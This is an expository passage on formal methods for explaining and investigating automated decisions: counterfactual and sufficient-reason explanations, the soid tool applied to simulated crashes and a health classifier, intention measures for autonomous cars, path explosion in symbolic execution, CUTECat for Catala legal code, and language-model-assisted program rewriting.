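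MACE was slower than its competitors, which needed at most 30 seconds per person. At an accuracy of 0.001, it averaged about a minute or less for trees and forests, but for neural networks it averaged from 79 seconds on COMPAS to more than nine hours on Adult. Karimi and colleagues also used real-number arithmetic, so their lower bounds are proved for an idealised version of each model, without rounding.

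Faster exact methods have since appeared, at least for groups of decision trees. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of solver on ten datasets, using MACE as the SMT method. Constraint programming, which rules out impossible values, did best overall. They also report that heuristic methods regularly recommend larger changes than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as large.

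### Which inputs are enough to fix the decision

A refused applicant may also want to know which facts guaranteed the refusal. These are the sufficient reasons described in the previous section. No two inputs are sufficient for the applicant with an income of 80, but for an applicant with an income of 40, income alone is sufficient, because their score would be 40 even with no debt and no late payments. This gives an "even if" explanation, also called a *semifactual*: even if you had owed nothing and always paid on time, the program would have refused you.

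To find a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, one starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the solver checks whether a different decision is possible. If it is, one fixes that input again. This takes one solver call per input and leaves a set in which every input is needed, though a different set may be smaller.

A set of inputs is *contrastive* if changing them can alter the decision but changing only some of them cannot. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the fact that every sufficient set must share at least one input with every contrastive set. Otherwise, the decision could change while every input in the sufficient set stayed fixed. For the applicant with an income of 80, each input is a contrastive set by itself, so a sufficient set must include all three.

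### How hard these questions are

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects known results on how hard these problems are, mostly for yes/no inputs. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and a ReLU network is a common type of neural network.

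| Model | Nearest change | Smallest sufficient set | Largest change that leaves the decision the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Group of decision diagrams | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Unknown |

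Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. One run of the model is enough to check a proposed change, but checking a proposed sufficient set requires showing that no values of the other inputs would alter the decision, which can itself be a hard problem.

Even finding a roughly nearest change is hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study the combined expression that Wachter and colleagues minimise, for models with yes/no inputs. They prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, groups of trees, and models that copy the decisions of the most similar past cases. The problem is hard because a small network can count how many clauses of a logical formula its input satisfies. Finding an input that produces the full count means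 solving the formula, so it can be hard to find any input that reaches the target, even one far from the original.

Artelt and colleagues suggest that it might be reasonable to accept a useful explanation rather than insist on the best one. That suits an applicant who wants advice, but not an investigator who wants to show that no small change would have altered the decision, because a heuristic search can't establish that. Their results also concern worst cases and leave the case of continuous inputs largely unresolved, so they don't predict how long a solver will take on a given lender's model.

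### What an explanation can guarantee

A nearest change works only if everything else stays as it was. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties, or axioms, that one might want from a method of explanation, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Four of the axioms are:

- *success*: every decision gets at least one explanation;
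- *novelty*: an explanation mentions only values that the actual case lacks;
- *weak validity*: giving the actual case those values changes the decision;
- *strong validity*: no case with those values gets the original decision.

For our applicant, "a debt of 5" is weakly valid but not strongly valid, because the program refuses someone with a debt of 5 and an income of 20. "An income of 170" is strongly valid within the ranges above, since even the largest debt and a bad payment record leave a score of 170 − 100 − 20 = 50. But the applicant would need to raise their income by 90 instead of 10.

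No method can always provide success, novelty and strong validity together. Suppose a stair light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and both are currently down, so the light is off. "If the first switch had been up" does not guarantee that the light is on, because the second might be up too. The same is true of the second switch, and if both are up, the light is off.

The conflict disappears if weak validity replaces strong validity. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the methods with all three properties are exactly those that rank the possible changes in a suitable way and return the top ones. Ranking by distance is one suitable way, so every distance-based method has all three properties. Amgoud and Cooper think people may prefer explanations of the form "if this had not been so, the decision would have been different", which are short and hold for any replacement value. Our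 applicant has no such explanation. "If you had not had exactly three late payments" fails because four late payments would not have helped.

Ignatiev and colleagues compromise by stating which other inputs have to stay the same. The applicant might be told, "With an income of 90 and the same debt, the program would have approved you, however many late payments you had." The solver first finds a contrastive set, here just the income, by returning inputs to their actual values one at a time for as long as some other decision remains possible. It then takes the approved case it has found and releases the unchanged inputs one at a time, as in the search for a sufficient set.

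This procedure minimises the set of inputs that change, but not the size of the changes. If the solver returns an income of 200 instead of 90, the debt can vary freely as well, so a larger change can give a wider guarantee.

They also tested a version, closer to David Lewis's account, that lists all the nearest cases, measured by the number of inputs changed. On 3,755 predictions by groups of trees, the listing exceeded a five-minute limit 428 times, and one completed list had 17,697 entries. The compromise took about two seconds on average and always finished. It changed 2.0 inputs on average, while an implementation of the Wachter method changed about 20, though that method minimises the total amount of change, not the number of inputs changed. DiCE, a popular heuristic tool, changed 2.3 and was faster, so the main advantage of the compromise over a good heuristic is its guarantee.

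### Changes that nobody could make

The nearest change may be absurd. In the law school experiment, race could only be 0 or 1, yet the search returned values such as 0.3. For the random forest that Karimi and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset, the nearest change sometimes required a person to become younger. It altered age in 20.4% of cases when they minimised the sum of the changes, and in 84.4% when they minimised the largest single change.

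Limits on how inputs may change are usually added as constraints. Karimi and colleagues required age to stay fixed and still found a change that altered the decision for everyone, although under the summed distance the necessary change roughly doubled for those affected by the constraint. A constraint can also let an input only increase or only decrease. Such limits are easier to add with a solver than with a gradient search, because they become part of the formula.

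But someone has to think of each constraint and be able to write it down. When a model predicted that one borrower would default the next month, Karimi and colleagues suggested a change that combined a payment of $390 instead of $40 with a graduate degree. This suggestion only helps if the borrower already has the degree. Limits on single inputs also miss combinations of values that never occur together, a problem Karimi and colleagues left for future work. Khouna and colleagues can exclude unusual combinations with a learned outlier detector, but the detector may make mistakes. Constraints can also make the search harder. For a perceptron, finding the nearest change takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if a neural network determines what is plausible.

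The reply therefore works for limits that people can state, such as a fixed age, but only partly for a general demand that the change be realistic. If no answer satisfies the constraints, the solver has proved that nothing the applicant could have done within those limits would have changed the decision.

A change the person could not make may be the most useful result for an investigator. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest change alters someone's race, the decision depended on race. The decision may still have depended on race when the nearest change leaves it alone, because changing another input may have been a smaller change. To test race directly, one can fix every other input and ask the solver whether any other value of race would have changed the decision. If the query is unsatisfiable, changing race alone would have made no difference for that person.

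## Experiments on a simulated car crash and a health risk classifier

Judson and colleagues built soid to apply these queries to running code, and tested it on driving software that causes a crash in a simulator and a health classifier that receives its data in the wrong units. They made both programs themselves, so they knew in advance what a good investigation should find.

### How soid works

After choosing a moment from the program's logs, the investigator writes the question as a short Python script. In the tool paper, Judson and colleagues divide the script into five functions. Take the loan applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 10 and three late payments, and the question of whether the program would have approved them with two or fewer:

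- `declare` lists the variables and their types, here the three inputs and the decision;
- `environmental` gives the limits on inputs from outside the program, here an income of 80, a debt of 10 and 0 to 2 late payments;
- `state` does the same for values the program stored earlier, of which the loan program has none;
- `falsified`, which is optional, describes the actual situation so that soid can exclude it;
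- `behavior` gives the condition on the output, here approval.

The script also specifies whether the query is factual, "might" or "would". Soid then runs KLEE-Float on the program, converts the resulting path constraints into Z3's format, adds the rest of the query and calls Z3. The investigator gets a yes or no, and a satisfying assignment if there is one. To connect a different symbolic execution engine, a programmer must write at least two functions, one to run the engine and one to convert its output. Soid already supports the standard version of KLEE for C and C++ programs without floating-point arithmetic.

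For the crash, Judson and colleagues also built a web interface that requires no programming. It runs a driving simulator called Gym-Duckietown, which stands in for a real vehicle and its logs. The user drags cars into place, runs the simulation and moves a slider to the critical moment. The user then changes another car's signal or position through menus and asks whether the car under investigation might or would have moved or stopped. Soid has no access to the simulator and works only from the car's code and logs.

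### Questions that build on earlier answers

Judson and colleagues call the overall procedure CLEAR, short for counterfactual-guided logic exploration. In each round, a person picks a moment, a scenario and a behaviour, and soid adds the answer to a list of proven facts. If the answer comes with an example, the person can examine it before choosing the next question. The person decides when to stop.

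A hypothetical example from Judson and colleagues shows why the order matters. A pedestrian crosses against the lights, hidden from a self-driving car by a truck. A roadside system mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late to avoid a collision. The investigator asks whether the warning made the car brake, and then whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, much of the blame falls on the roadside system, because its mistake changed what the car did. If both are no, the car would have carried on even with a correct warning, which suggests the car is at fault instead.

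The name CLEAR is modelled on CEGAR (counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), a standard automatic method for proving properties of programs. CEGAR works on a simplified version of the program that groups many states together. This version can do everything the real program can do, and possibly more. Suppose we want to prove that the loan program never approves anyone with an income of at most 60 and a debt of at least 10, and the simplified version ignores debt.

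1. The checker finds an apparent counterexample, an approval at an income of 60, because the simplified version doesn't distinguish applicants with large debts from applicants with none.
2. It compares this with the real program, which never approves that income with a debt of 10 or more. The counterexample is therefore spurious. If it had been real, the property would have been false.
3. It refines the simplified version by separating debts of at least 10 from smaller ones, and tries again. The score can now be at most 60 − 20 = 40, so the proof succeeds.

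CEGAR can run unattended because someone has stated the property in advance, and that property determines which details matter and when to stop. Judson and colleagues assume that no such property is available, so a person has to decide both. They describe CLEAR as a kind of refinement, in which any behaviour is possible at the start, as far as the investigator knows, and each answer rules some of it out. But they say this connection is purely theoretical for now. It might eventually allow a tool to suggest informative questions.

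### Three cars with different rewards

In the simulated crash described at the start, the other car signalled right but went straight on. Judson and colleagues produced three versions of the self-driving car, which run the same C code but call different models trained by Q-learning. Q-learning estimates, by trial and error, how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate.

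The *standard* car lost a lot of reward for crashing, gained some for speed, and lost none for moving without the right of way if it was safe. The *impatient* car gained reward for speed and lost none for a collision. The *pathological* car gained 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its journey. All three caused this crash, but a fourth, *defensive* car did not.

Judson and colleagues chose two questions to tell the three apart. The signal question is whether a different turn signal could have kept the car still. The waiting question supposes that the self-driving car had arrived first and that the other car was not signalling a turn, and asks whether the self-driving car would have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path. They predicted these answers:

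| Car | Could another signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The queries they ran gave the following results. Each cell shows the answer and the average total time over ten runs, in seconds.

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | Yes, 4.2 | Yes, 4.2 | Yes, 4.2 | 1 |
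| Any signal: would it always move? | No, 7.8 | Yes, 7.7 | Yes, 7.7 | 3 |
| Any signal: might it stay still? | Yes, 7.8 | No, 7.7 | No, 7.7 | 3 |
| Any signal, position 1.0 to 1.5: would it always move? | No, 179.7 | Yes, 220.1 | No, 166.1 | 19 |
| Any signal, position 1.0 to 1.5: might it stay still? | Yes, 195.2 | No, 138.5 | Yes, 279.5 | 19 |
| Any signal, third car present: would it always move? | No, 16.7 | Yes, 16.7 | Yes, 16.5 | 3 |
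| Any signal, third car present: might it stay still? | Yes, 16.3 | No, 16.5 | No, 16.7 | 3 |

The answers are consistent with each other, since all nine pairs of "would" and "might" queries have opposite answers, as they should.

The answers to the signal question are as predicted for all three cars. The query that varies the other car's position is the closest match to the waiting question, and its answer for the standard car is yes instead of the predicted no. This query also lets the signal vary, and its range includes the logged position, 1.376, so it covers every situation in the signal query. Because the solver had found a signal that keeps the standard car still at 1.376, the position query had to succeed too. Its answer is therefore not a sign that the standard car sets traps.

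None of the published queries matches the waiting question exactly. An exact query would fix the signal to "no turn" and restrict the position to places where the other car has not yet reached the junction. Judson and colleagues report that the results show the distinctive behaviour they expected. This is true in the sense that each car has a different pair of answers: yes and yes for the standard car, no and no for the impatient car, and no and yes for the pathological car. But the standard and pathological cars differ only in their answers to the signal question.

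The impatient car's result best shows what a solver adds. For the position query, soid proved that the car moves in every combination of position and signal that the query covers. There are about 12.6 million of these combinations if the program stores the position as a 32-bit number.

### What made some queries slow

Fifteen of the 21 queries finished in under 17 seconds on a workstation with 64 GB of memory. The other six, which varied the position, took between 138 and 280 seconds. Judson and colleagues draw three conclusions from these timings, some better supported by the data than others.

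They conclude that "would" and "might" versions of a question take nearly the same time. This is unusual, because proving that something always holds is often much harder than finding one example. They attribute the result to the small scope of questions asked after the event. The total times agree to within half a second when the position is fixed. When the position varies, the queries about the pathological car took 166 seconds for "would" and 280 for "might", while those about the impatient car took 220 seconds for "would" and 139 for "might".

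Most of these gaps have nothing to do with the form of the question. For the pathological car, symbolic execution took 141 seconds for one query and 254 for the other, although soid runs the same symbolic execution for both, on the same code and scenario. The most likely cause is variation between runs, but this is hard to judge because the published averages don't include any measure of spread. A fairer comparison uses only the time Z3 spent on the final formula. Z3 took 17.3 and 17.5 seconds for the pathological car and 4.6 seconds both times for the impatient car, which supports the conclusion. The results for the standard car don't support it, since Z3 took 17 seconds for the would query and 54 for the might query.

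In the position queries, Z3 needed 4.6 seconds to prove that the impatient car never stays still, but 17 to 54 seconds to find a situation in which one of the other cars does. These times contradict another statement by Judson and colleagues, that positive and negative results took nearly the same time. It may be easier to reject a path on which the car always moves than to find exact floating-point values that fit a path on which it stops.

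Their second conclusion, that ranges of floating-point values make the analysis slow, is well supported. Varying the position raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the total time by a factor of between 18 and 36. The extra paths alone don't explain the slowdown. Going from one path to three added only about 0.4 seconds of symbolic execution, and at that rate 19 paths would have taken about 7 seconds, not 126 to 254. The engine probably spent most of its time checking which branches were feasible, since each check now involved a range of floating-point numbers instead of a choice among three signals.

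The third conclusion is that soid successfully ignored a detail with no bearing on the decision. Judson and colleagues say this because adding a third car outside the junction created no new paths, although it roughly doubled the total time. However, the test fixed the third car's position. If the investigator had left that position open, the engine might have forked on it wherever the code checked for nearby cars, even if the checks made no difference to the final decision.

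### A patient measured in the wrong units

For the health example, Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Pima Indians dataset, a set of medical records often used to predict diabetes. As described earlier, the C program around the tree treats pounds and inches as kilograms and metres. This makes the body mass index about 703 times too small, an error that examining the tree alone would not reveal. The patient in their test weighs about 250 pounds.

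The factual query took 0.8 seconds and one path to confirm that the program had classified the patient as low risk. Judson and colleagues then removed every restriction on weight and asked whether any value would have led to a high-risk classification. The answer was yes, and finding it took 4.0 seconds and two paths. The solver took 1.7 seconds of that, which is quick for a formula that includes floating-point division.

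Judson and colleagues conclude that weight was a cause of the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to it. The solver's "yes" supports only the first claim, because a program with the correct units would also classify some weights as high risk. The size of the weight is more informative. If the tree's cut-off were an index of 30, a patient 70 inches tall would have to weigh 30 × 70² = 147,000 pounds to reach it in this program. A better query would limit the weight to, for example, 1,000 pounds. The patient's index could then never exceed about 0.2, so the solver would prove that no weight within that limit leads to a high-risk result. That proof would point an investigator to the index calculation.

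### From answers to purpose

Judson and colleagues want to establish why a program acted as it did, because the law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than accidents. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." In their *functional* view of intention, a court cannot replay a person's thoughts, so it finds that the person caused harm on purpose if the facts show behaviour consistent with that purpose. An investigator can describe a program's decisions in the same way, without claiming that the car has a mind, and use the description to judge whoever is answerable for the program. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should treat a fault that makes a program look malicious when the company's records show no intent to do harm.

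Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also infer intention from behaviour, but they score a system as a whole instead of investigating one harmful act, so their proposed test would not show whether a particular crash was deliberate. The test rates purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4 and averages the ratings. A high average would justify closer human oversight. They say the test still needs validation.

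The crash study shows that well-chosen questions can distinguish cars whose purposes are already known. It is much weaker evidence that an investigator could identify the purpose of an unfamiliar car. Judson and colleagues trained the three cars to differ, and even rewarded the pathological car for the behaviour that the waiting question was used to detect. That car gained 10 points for stopping at the entrance to an empty junction while other cars were waiting to enter, and lost 10 for moving. A more demanding test would be to give investigators cars that someone else had trained and measure how often they identified the purpose correctly.

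Cars designed for different purposes can also produce the same answers. A careful designer might make a car ignore turn signals, because drivers often forget to cancel them, and move only when the other car is far enough away. If that car misjudged the gap in this crash, a different signal from the other car would not have kept it still, but a different position of the other car might have. These are the same answers as for the pathological car. More questions could distinguish the two, such as whether the car also waits when the junction is empty, but the investigator has to think of the innocent explanation first.

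### Measuring how close the choices came to causing harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take an approach that depends less on the choice of questions. They compare what the car did with the most and least dangerous things it could have done. This requires a model of the car's surroundings. They use a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the road, the actions available to the car in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.

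From this model, a program computes three probabilities of a collision at each moment: P_max under the most dangerous way of driving, P_min under the safest, and P under the car's actual way of driving. Two measures follow:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient is 1 if the car drove in the way most likely to cause a collision and 0 if it drove in the way least likely to. For example, suppose the car's choices could make the probability of a collision as high as P_max = 0.9 or as low as P_min = 0.1, and the way it drove made the probability P = 0.7. The scope of agency is then 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 - 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. The quotient for a whole sequence of events is an average over its moments, with more weight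 on those at which the car had more influence.

One experiment simulates an accident in which a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so the car had little chance to affect what happened and the result is weak evidence. In such cases, the method generates similar scenarios, here by changing the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocks the view. It averages the results and keeps adding scenarios until it reaches a verdict or a set limit. A finding of intention requires an average quotient of at least 0.75, a finding of no intention requires at most 0.25, and both require a scope of agency of at least 0.5.

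| Car | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) explains that he and his colleagues designed these cars by hand. The opportunistic car tries to reach the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, while the reckless one ignores the pedestrian. The experiment therefore has the same limitation as the study of the three cars at the junction. Cano Córdoba says that a fuller test would compare the measure with people's own judgments of what each car intended.

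The verdict also depends on which ways of driving count as alternatives. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude any that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Suppose P is 0.5, P_max is 0.9 and the safest reasonable driving gives a P_min of 0.3. The quotient is then 0.33. If a car that never leaves its parking space also counts, P_min falls to 0 and the quotient rises to 0.56, even though the car under investigation drove the same way. The stopping rule is another weakness, because a borderline car might cross a threshold by luck after enough batches of scenarios.

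This method deals more directly with harm than soid does. It could distinguish the pathological car from the careful car that ignores signals, because it measures whether the car's choices made a collision more likely. But it needs a correct model of how pedestrians and other drivers behave, which is often unavailable, and a description of the car's behaviour in every state of that model. It also samples scenarios, while soid can prove a statement about millions of them from the code alone.

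Soid has an advantage when a program acts on false information. In an example from Cano Córdoba, a car misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 and accelerates in slow zones. The car appears to be speeding on purpose when judged against the true limits, and he argues that the effect on other road users is the same as if it were. An investigator using soid would start from the limit the car recorded, 80. A query that changed this value to 30 would show that the car would have slowed down, so the fault lies in how it reads signs, not in how it responds to them.

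## Why large programs are hard to encode and what helps

The hardest queries in the soid experiments produced 19 paths, but larger decision programs can have more paths than any engine could follow. Suppose the loan program receives a record of the applicant's last twelve monthly payments and counts the late ones itself, instead of receiving the count as an input. The loop always runs twelve times, but on each pass the program tests whether that payment was late. If the record is symbolic, every test doubles the number of paths, so one year of payments gives 2¹² = 4,096 paths. Two years give about 16.8 million, and five years give about 10¹⁸. At a thousand paths per second, an engine would need about four seconds for one year of payments, nearly five hours for two years and more than 36 million years for five.

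A program with n independent branches can have up to 2ⁿ paths. Researchers call this growth *path explosion*. If the length of the record is also unknown, the loop can fork without end.

### Where the costs come from

The number of paths is only one of the difficulties. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows several in a simplified piece of libtiff, a library that reads TIFF image files. Each file contains a list of entries and a 16-bit number for the list's length. The code loops over the entries, so when the file is symbolic, execution forks at the loop test on every pass, for up to 65,535 passes.

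Further on, the code multiplies the image's width, height, samples per pixel and bits per sample to calculate how much memory it needs. This creates no new paths, but for any later condition on the result, the solver must reason about a product of several unknowns, and that product may overflow. Such a formula can be hard to solve even when the program has few paths.

The code then requests a block of memory of that unknown size and prints a message about the compression method. Many engines can't represent a block of unknown size, and they need a model of the printing library to follow the print call. A faster solver wouldn't help here, because the difficulty is in expressing what the program does. Similarly, having fewer paths wouldn't make the multiplication easier.

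Input from outside the program raises the same problem. Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, describe a short server program that stores and looks up values. It waits for network messages in an endless loop and keeps its data in a linked list, and KLEE handles even this program poorly. In programs that run several threads at once, the order of the threads' steps is also unknown. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the same inputs may lead to different decisions depending on the order.

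A program might accept a file only when the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) matches a stored value. Bit-vectors can express the hash computation exactly, but to find a matching file, the solver would have to reverse a function designed to be irreversible.

### What a shortcut does to the answer

Most remedies change what the formula covers, and this determines which answers an investigator can still rely on.

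| What the formula covers | If the solver finds an example | If the solver proves there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the program does | The example is real | The proof holds |
| Only part of what the program does | The example is real | The proof holds only for that part |
| Everything the program does, and possibly more | The example may be impossible | The proof holds |
| Something that merely resembles the program | The example may be impossible | The result proves nothing about the program |

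An engine that runs out of time halfway through the code can still support a "might" claim, but not a "would" claim. An impossible example does less harm than a false proof, because running the program on it shows the mistake.

A partial result is much more useful if someone can say which inputs it covers. If the engine stops the payment loop after twelve passes, the investigator can add "the record has at most twelve months" to the scenario, and a yes to a "would" query is then a full proof of a narrower claim. If someone stops the engine after an hour instead, there may be no simple way to describe the paths it explored. A court is unlikely to be persuaded by a proof that covers only the inputs the tool happened to reach.

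### Cutting the number of paths

The easiest remedy is to narrow the question. If the investigator fixes ten of the twelve payments at their logged values and leaves two open, the payment loop has four paths. An answer limited to that scenario is usually enough for a question about one refused applicant, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know how the program treats everyone.

Merging keeps the whole range of inputs. After the loop, the loan program uses only the number of late payments, not which ones they were. An engine that merges all states with the same count therefore finishes the year with 13 states instead of 4,096. Write P(k, j) for the condition that j of the first k payments were late, and Lₖ for "payment k was late". Each merged condition then follows from two earlier ones:

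P(k, j) = (P(k − 1, j − 1) ∧ Lₖ) ∨ (P(k − 1, j) ∧ ¬Lₖ).

Encoding five years of payments takes 1,890 of these short definitions instead of 10¹⁸ paths, and the result is exact. Merging works well here because a count can take only a few values. If the program added up the amounts overdue instead, nearly every path might end with a different total, and the engine could merge the paths only by building a very long expression.

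A *function summary* saves work on code that a program calls repeatedly. Suppose the lender's program calls a function with four paths once for each of the twelve payments. An engine that follows every combination must explore 4¹² paths, about 16.8 million. It can instead explore the function once, write its four paths as a small formula like Π, and insert a copy with fresh variable names at each call. The twelve copies contain 48 entries. This is exact if the summary includes every path and everything the function changes in memory. A looser summary, such as "the result is 0 or 1", is easier to write but allows results that the function never returns for the given inputs. A "would" proof based on it still holds, but an example may depend on one of those results.

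Engines can also reuse the solver's work, which reduces the computation needed for each path without changing which paths are explored. After solving A ∧ B ∧ C, an engine often needs to solve A ∧ B ∧ ¬C next. An *incremental* solver removes only C and keeps what it has worked out from A and B. This works best when the engine always returns to the most recent fork, because only the last few conditions change.

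### Replacing a loop with an invariant

None of these remedies is enough for a loop with no fixed limit. A verifier can handle one by replacing it with an invariant. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, work through a program like this one, in which y starts with an unknown value:

```
x = 1
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
```

The claim is that y is less than 10 at the end. A suitable invariant is x = 1 ∨ x + y = 11, and proving the claim takes three checks:

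- The invariant holds before the first pass, because x = 1.
- Every pass preserves it. The body sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, so the new values add up to 11.
- Together with the exit condition, it implies the claim. The loop ends when x > 10, so x is not 1, and y = 11 − x is at most 0.

An engine could easily unroll ten passes, but the three checks would be just as short for a loop of ten billion.

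An invariant usually captures only part of what the loop does. For the payment loop, a simple invariant is that the number of late payments lies between 0 and the number of payments read so far. This is enough to prove that the program would approve anyone with an income of 100 and a debt of 10, whatever their payment record, because their score is 80, or 60 after the deduction. It isn't enough to prove that the program approves an applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 10 and no late payments, even though it does. The invariant also allows a count of 5 for this applicant, so the solver can return a refusal that could never happen. A stronger invariant would relate the count to the individual payments. No procedure can find a strong enough invariant for every program, so in practice someone has to supply one or a tool has to guess.

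### A large success on French housing benefits

CUTECat, the concolic tool for the legal language Catala, shows that exhaustive exploration can work well on a suitable program. Mistakes in programs that implement law are expensive. Goutagny and colleagues cite Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and led to $2.2 billion in unplanned spending.

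Catala follows the structure of legislation, which states a general rule and then lists exceptions, often in other articles. If one exception applies, it replaces the general rule. If two apply and the law does not rank them, the program stops with a conflict error. It also stops if no rule applies. The French housing benefits program has 251 of these rule structures, 171 "if" statements and 139 statements that choose among listed cases. If each had just two independent outcomes, there would be more than 10¹⁶⁸ paths. CUTECat explored the rental benefits with 186,390 tests, so the branches are clearly far from independent, presumably because one fact about a household, such as where it lives, determines many of them at once.

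To measure how much the optimisations helped, Goutagny and colleagues limited the scenario to households in mainland France with fewer than ten children. CUTECat took 100 minutes and generated 24,995 tests with no optimisations, compared with 47 minutes and 17,435 tests with all of them.

Incremental solving gave the largest gain, cutting the time spent in the solver from 2,262 seconds to 70, a factor of 32. Used alone, though, it cut the total time only from 100 minutes to 72, because CUTECat spends most of its time on this program running the rules. The number of tests fell because CUTECat merges cases that have the same result. For example, one rule lists nine parts of France and gives "true" for six and "false" for three. A naive engine explores nine branches there, while CUTECat explores two. Merging loses nothing, since the rule treats the grouped cases identically.

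Legal rules suit the method for reasons besides the absence of loops. Catala programs are deterministic and use exact numbers instead of floats. Most conditions compare sums of money or numbers of people, which solvers handle well. On the full program, CUTECat made 1.34 million solver calls, which took 366 seconds in total, about 1.5% of the running time. By comparison, the 19 paths of the driving code took minutes.

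The existing program was mature, so Goutagny and colleagues planted errors in it to test CUTECat. They made 20 faulty versions by removing exceptions, duplicating an exception or reversing a rule's condition, and confirmed by hand that each change caused a problem. CUTECat found all 20, in 0.55 seconds on average. Each error made the program stop with a conflict or without an answer. If someone typed a rate of 15% instead of 10%, the program would still run but pay the wrong amount, and a person would have to find the error by comparing the results with the law.

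CUTECat tries to make that comparison easier. A solver asked for an income above $10,000 may return $10,000.01, which is awkward to use in hand calculations. CUTECat therefore queries the solver again for multiples of 100, then of 10, then whole amounts. On the narrower scenario, 87% of the tests could use multiples of 100, and only 30 of the 17,435 needed cents. The extra queries added about 4% to the running time.

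On the unmodified program, CUTECat found one real conflict, involving people who rent a single bedroom and share it with others. The programmer who wrote the Catala version had already found it by hand and asked the authorities, who considered the case unlikely and gave no ruling. Some other tests described households that cannot exist, such as overseas households in housing zone 3, although all overseas territories appear to be in zone 2. As with soid, someone who knows the subject has to supply limits on the inputs.

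### Where ordinary verifiers stand

Most software has loops, pointers and floats, and the best public test of verifiers for such code is the annual Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest competition, which evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. Each task consists of a program and a property, such as "this function is never called" or "no signed integer overflows". A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. Some tasks are based on real software, including Linux device drivers and, in 836 tasks, a module that Intel uses to protect virtual machines.

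The scoring strongly discourages guessing. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, while a correctly reported bug earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. For many tasks, the verifier must also produce a *witness*, a file that helps a separate tool confirm the result. But the competition had no supported format for correctness witnesses for the tasks on function calls in programs that rely on arrays, floats or dynamically allocated memory, so a proof about such a program counts if it matches the expected answer, even though no separate tool has confirmed it. Driving code is full of floats, so an investigator who wanted an independent check of a verifier's proof would also lack a supported witness format.

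Loops remain a serious obstacle even in small programs. Pirzada and colleagues gave each verifier ten minutes for each of 154 programs from the competition's loop categories. CPAchecker, a well-established verifier, solved 76, while 2LS solved 57 and ESBMC solved 43.

### Help from language models

Several recent tools use language models to get past these obstacles. Whether the result is still a proof depends on what the language model is allowed to do.

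Symbolon has a language model rewrite the program before symbolic execution. In the TIFF example, the engine receives a 300-byte file with room for at most 23 entries, so Symbolon limits the loop to 23 passes. It also replaces the unknown memory size with a constant and removes the printing. Zhu and colleagues had a model search for such rewrites on 2,416 short competition programs. They kept the rewrites whose tests reached more of the original code and condensed them into a library of 211 "skills", which an agent applies to larger projects.

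On 32 widely used programs, Zhu and colleagues report that KLEE's tests reached 3.69 times as many lines on average after rewriting, within the same 12-hour limit. The rewriting took 21 minutes and cost $11.58 per program. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT 5.5 raised coverage by another 23.5%. Even so, with one of KLEE's standard search strategies and the default model, the tests reached 5,336 lines per program, about 13% of the average program's length.

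The rewritten program may also behave differently from the original. TIFF files can store their bytes in either of two orders, and Symbolon's version keeps only one, so a proof about the rewritten code would leave out half of the valid formats. Symbolon therefore runs every test on the original program. This makes it good for finding bugs, including 21 new ones in the Linux kernel, and for supporting a "might" claim, but it can't support a "would" claim.

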